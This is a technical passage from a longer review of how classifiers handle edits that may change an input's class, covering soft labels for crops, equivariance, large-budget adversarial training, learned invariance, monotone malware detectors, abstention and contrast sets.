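A crop often makes an image harder to recognise without turning it into anything else. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, therefore keep the original class but lower its probability in the training label as the crop gets harsher:

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

Here v is the share of the image that remains visible, p_min is the probability of guessing the class by chance, and k controls the shape of the curve. They chose k = 2, which roughly matches how people's recognition declines as more of an object is covered. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the original class gets 75% of the label's probability if half the image is visible, 37% if a fifth is visible, and 1% if nothing is. The rest is divided equally among the other classes. In the most accurate version, harsher crops also count for less in the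 training loss.

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Mild crops, inherited labels | 20.80% |
| Harsh crops, inherited labels | 22.99% |
| Equally reduced confidence for every image | 19.47% |
| Confidence that depends on the crop | 18.31% |

*Results for a small network, ResNet-18, according to Liu and colleagues*

The last method also drew its crops from a different distribution, but that change alone lowered the error by only about 0.4 points. On ImageNet photographs with 80% of the area covered, a larger network's accuracy rose from 3.4% to 19.0% when the researchers combined soft labels with another kind of augmentation.

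The formula uses the same curve for every image, though Liu and colleagues point out that a tiger may be recognisable from a patch of stripes, while a small piece of a cloak could be almost any garment. It also doesn't identify which other class a crop now shows. If a crop keeps 30% of a photograph of a car and shows only a wheel, the formula gives "car" 51% and divides the remaining 49% equally among ImageNet's other 999 classes. The class for wheels therefore gets about 0.05%. The new label is less wrong than the inherited one, but "car" is still by far its most likely class. The label correction by Dong and colleagues could do better because it uses a network's probabilities for the edited image.

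### Changing the goal of training

Adversarial training asks a classifier to give every allowed edit the original's label. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this is the wrong goal even when the edits never change the most likely class. Let P(x) be the true probabilities of the classes for an image x, f(x) the classifier's probabilities, and B(x) the set of allowed edits. The usual goal is to minimise the average over x of

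max over x′ in B(x) of KL(P(x) ‖ f(x′)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another, which is zero if they are identical. Pang and colleagues change one symbol:

max over x′ in B(x) of KL(P(x′) ‖ f(x′)).

The classifier now has to match the true probabilities of the edited image. This is called local equivariance because the classifier's answer should change when those probabilities do, whereas the usual goal, local invariance, is to keep the answer the same.

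Suppose an edit takes an image from 90% cat and 10% dog to 70% cat and 30% dog. A classifier that reports exactly these probabilities has zero error for this edit under the new goal but an error of about 0.12 under the usual goal, so training on the usual goal would push it away from the correct probabilities.

The difficulty is that nobody knows P(x′). Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a true distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. They then prove that

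|R_usual − C| ≤ R_new ≤ R_usual + C,

where R_usual and R_new are the errors under the two goals and C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore also limits the new one, but only up to a point. Once R_usual is below C, the classifier varies less than the truth does, and reducing R_usual further raises the lower limit on R_new. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for robust overfitting.

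The inequality also applies to the failure on turned digits. If the data consists of 6s and 9s and the allowed edits include a half-turn, the true probabilities can switch completely, and C reaches its maximum of 2. A classifier that always gives the inherited label has R_usual = 0, so its R_new must also be 2, the worst possible score.

The experiments don't test this case. Pang and colleagues replaced KL with the squared difference between the probabilities, but still trained with inherited labels. With a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unedited images rose from 82.46% to 82.80%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.39% to 49.63%. With a much larger network, the two accuracies rose from 86.94% to 88.57% and from 63.58% to 63.74%. These gains are useful and require no extra computation, but they support the squared loss more than they support equivariance. The evaluation also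 assumes that the most likely class is the same for every allowed edit, so it would still count "8" as the right answer for an 8 that has become a 3.

### Training on edits that may change the class

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) try to account for edits that change an image's class. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. At this budget, some edited photographs look unchanged and others partly resemble another class. In one standard method of adversarial training, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unedited images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

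The method increases the size of the edits during training. It treats all edits up to 12/255 as label-preserving. Once the edits exceed that size, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

In one, the attack has to fool the network while keeping the picture similar to a person's eye. It maximises

classification loss − λ · LPIPS(x, x′),

where LPIPS is a measure of visual difference that agrees fairly well with human judgements. The network then learns to give the edited image the same probabilities as the original.

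In the other, the edit may change what the picture shows. The attack makes a large edit x + D and a version x + d that it has cut back to the current budget. The training target for f(x + d) is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + D).

Suppose the network gives the original 90% frog and 10% deer, and the large edit 30% frog and 70% deer. With α = 0.8, the target is 78% frog and 22% deer. Training therefore allows the network to assign a lower probability to "frog" as the picture becomes more like a deer.

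| Test | AWP (a leading earlier method) | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 85.36% | 85.32% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| Two attacks that mostly keep the label, 16/255 | 30.87% | 35.31% |

*Accuracy of a large network on CIFAR-10, according to Addepalli and colleagues*

The method's weakness is that it uses the network's own prediction on the large edit in place of a human label. This is reasonable for photographs, because edits designed to fool a robust network often look like the new class to people too. It would probably fail for a digit classifier that ignores the strokes distinguishing a 3 from an 8. Such a network would still predict "8" after the large edit, so the mixed target would also be "8". The method can help preserve a network's existing sensitivity to a change, but it doesn't train the network to detect changes it currently ignores.

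Without human labels for the edited test images, it is also hard to tell whether the mixed target worked. With f(x) alone as the target, a small network's accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 23.65%. The network may have been more robust or may have ignored more real changes.

Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that the effect of a given budget depends on a photograph's contrast. Fairly small edits could change what people would see in low-contrast pictures, but high-contrast pictures could be edited more without this happening. Their method gained most on the high-contrast pictures. Setting the budget by contrast would be a simple improvement over using a single number for every image, though contrast is only one of the things that determine how easily a picture changes class.

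### Learning the range of edits

Instead of choosing the edits in advance, a developer can let the training data determine how far they may go. Augerino, a method that Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced, does this for rotations, shifts and similar changes. For rotations, it turns each training image by a random angle between −θ and θ, and adjusts both the network and θ to minimise

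average classification loss − λθ².

The second term favours a wide range, so θ keeps growing as long as turning the images doesn't make them harder to classify. When the turns start making 6s look like 9s, the classification loss rises and θ stops growing.

Benton and colleagues tested this on three tasks that call for different amounts of invariance:

- For digits that already appear at every angle, Augerino learned to use all rotations, and the network classified 98.9% of test images correctly.
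- For two video game characters, the network had to name the character and say whether it was upright or upside down. The pictures were within 45 degrees of one position or the other, so a further turn of up to 45 degrees could not change the label. Augerino learned approximately that range.
- For photographs of faces, the label was the angle of rotation itself, and Augerino learned no invariance to rotation.

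They report that the choice of λ hardly matters, since even a small λ widens the range until widening it further would fit the data worse. The form of the penalty seems to matter more. In *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022), a related method, AugNet, found the correct angle with its own penalty but missed it with Augerino's.

Augerino applies one range of edits to every input. This works poorly for a collection of digits and animals, because an upside-down cat is still a cat but an upside-down 6 is no longer a 6. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) addresses this by learning a separate range for each class. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) trains a second module that produces a distribution of edits for each input. The module could then allow every rotation for the cat and only small ones for the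 6. To do this, it must distinguish between the two images, but it doesn't need to identify the digit or animal.

These methods are limited by what the training data covers. If a collection contains 6s but no 9s, the training loss doesn't penalize turning a 6 upside down. The methods also can't account for how an attacker will behave. If only zip tools have the secret marker in the training data, erasing it raises the loss, so the method would keep it even though ransomware authors may soon copy it.

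### Features that an attacker can only increase

An attacker can often add code to malware but not remove it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) builds this limit into the detector. It uses features that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of sections in a file, and a monotone scoring rule, meaning that the score never falls when a feature rises. If a program's score is already above the alarm threshold, no allowed edit can bring it below.

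This is weaker than invariance because it only prevents added code from changing the detector's answer from "malicious" to "harmless". Added code can still change the answer from "harmless" to "malicious", as it should if that code is ransomware.

Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features by hand and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught.

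| Detector | Features | AUC | Programs still caught after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that never fell in known attacks | 95.2% | 100% |

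The monotone rule didn't help with the EMBER features, because an attacker can lower many of them. For instance, adding text to a program lowers the share of every character not in that text. With the hand-picked features, the guarantee held, but detection became much worse. The ordinary trees were nearly as robust on the same features and detected malware far better, so most of the practical protection came from the choice of features.

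ERDALT, their other method, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx, the first function's call count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can combine the two counts into one feature and apply a monotone rule to it. Wang and colleagues merged equivalent functions for the same purpose, but had to specify the equivalences in advance.

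The guarantees cover only the edits on the list. The hand-picked features were chosen on the assumption that the attacker can't change the malware's source code, and an attacker who can may be able to reduce them. Even for the attacks tested, the perfect scores in the table leave some doubt, since a classifier with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% could still show no failures in 200 programs.

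A monotone detector also has to ignore evidence that a program is harmless if an attacker could add it. It could not lower a program's score for having the zip makers' marker, so it would be less accurate while only zip tools used the marker.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, build the attacker's limits into adversarial training instead. Their detector reads reports of what a program did when it ran. Their attack makes only changes to a report that an attacker could achieve by modifying a real program, whereas a conventional attack might produce a report that no working program could generate. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. They recommend training against all the edits an attacker could feasibly make, and possibly no others, because training against unrealistic edits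 can reduce both accuracy and robustness to real attacks.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also decline to answer when variants of an input belong to different classes. In the earlier example, a detector had to treat two forms of program alike, and 56 of the 100 programs with those forms were ransomware, so any single answer is wrong for at least 44 of them. If sending a program to a human analyst costs less than 44% as much as an error, the detector should send all 100.

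Abstaining also avoids the contradiction in long chains of edits, because a classifier can output "don't know" somewhere along the chain instead of switching directly from one class to another.

Abstaining can leave many inputs unclassified. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes centred on −2 and +2, an attacker who could shift any value by 1 raised the lowest possible error to 15.9%. If the classifier abstains between −1 and +1, the error under the same attack falls to 2.3%. But it also abstains on about 16% of inputs when nobody attacks, and an attacker can make it abstain on about 48%. A spam filter that passes doubtful messages to a person could then send more than that person can review.

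Classifiers usually abstain when their confidence is low, so their confidence scores need to match how often they are right. Softer labels can help. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues combined softer labels with another augmentation method and reduced the average gap between a large network's confidence and its accuracy from 4.9 to 1.8 percentage points.

However, abstaining when confidence is low doesn't protect against excessive invariance. If a digit classifier ignores the strokes that turn an 8 into a 3, those strokes can't make it less confident. The certified classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested would, by design, never abstain when someone edits a certified image within the budget.

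### Testing for too much invariance

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets as a way to detect this failure. To build one, experts make small edits to test examples, usually ones that change the correct label, and record the new labels. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by as much as 25% in some cases.

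Scoring the examples in pairs makes the test stricter. Suppose a film review classifier labels 90% of the original reviews correctly but never changes its answer after a small edit that reverses the correct label. It gets no pair fully right, while random guessing between two classes would get 25% of them. Its robust accuracy could still be 90%, because that measure counts a correct answer as robust when it stays the same after an edit.

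The hand-edited digits and the vulnerable and repaired functions that Risse and Böhme collected work in the same way. Both sets revealed failures that standard tests had missed.

A classifier that changes its answer after any edit could do well on a contrast set alone, since nearly every edit in the set changes the label. A complete test therefore needs at least three versions of each example, and the classifier passes only if it gets all of them right. For a 6, these might be the original, a copy turned by five degrees, and a copy turned upside down, with the labels 6, 6 and 9.

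Contrast sets, like any human review, are expensive and cover only the distinctions their authors thought of. They also measure ordinary performance near the boundary between classes, not the worst case, because nobody searches for the edit a particular classifier handles worst.

### How much does the defender need to know already?

One objection is that all these remedies need the knowledge that the classifier was supposed to supply. To know which edits to an image of a 6 preserve its label, one has to know what makes it a 6. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for measures of distance between images, showing that a perfect measure would itself be a perfect classifier.

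The objection is weaker against an imperfect remedy. People can label a few hundred edited examples during development, even though they could never label the millions of inputs the classifier will receive later. Augerino needs no knowledge beyond the ordinary training labels. The monotone malware detector relies on the fact that adding unused code doesn't make a malicious program harmless, which an engineer can know without knowing which programs are malicious.

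Such facts hold only for particular tasks. A monotone rule would be a mistake in a vulnerability detector, because adding a length check can fix a vulnerable function.

The objection is strongest when the classifier generates its own training targets, as in the method by Addepalli and colleagues. Consistency training for language models has the same weakness when the model's response to the plain request is already wrong. In both cases, checking some of the targets by hand would show how often they are wrong, and would take much less work than labelling everything.
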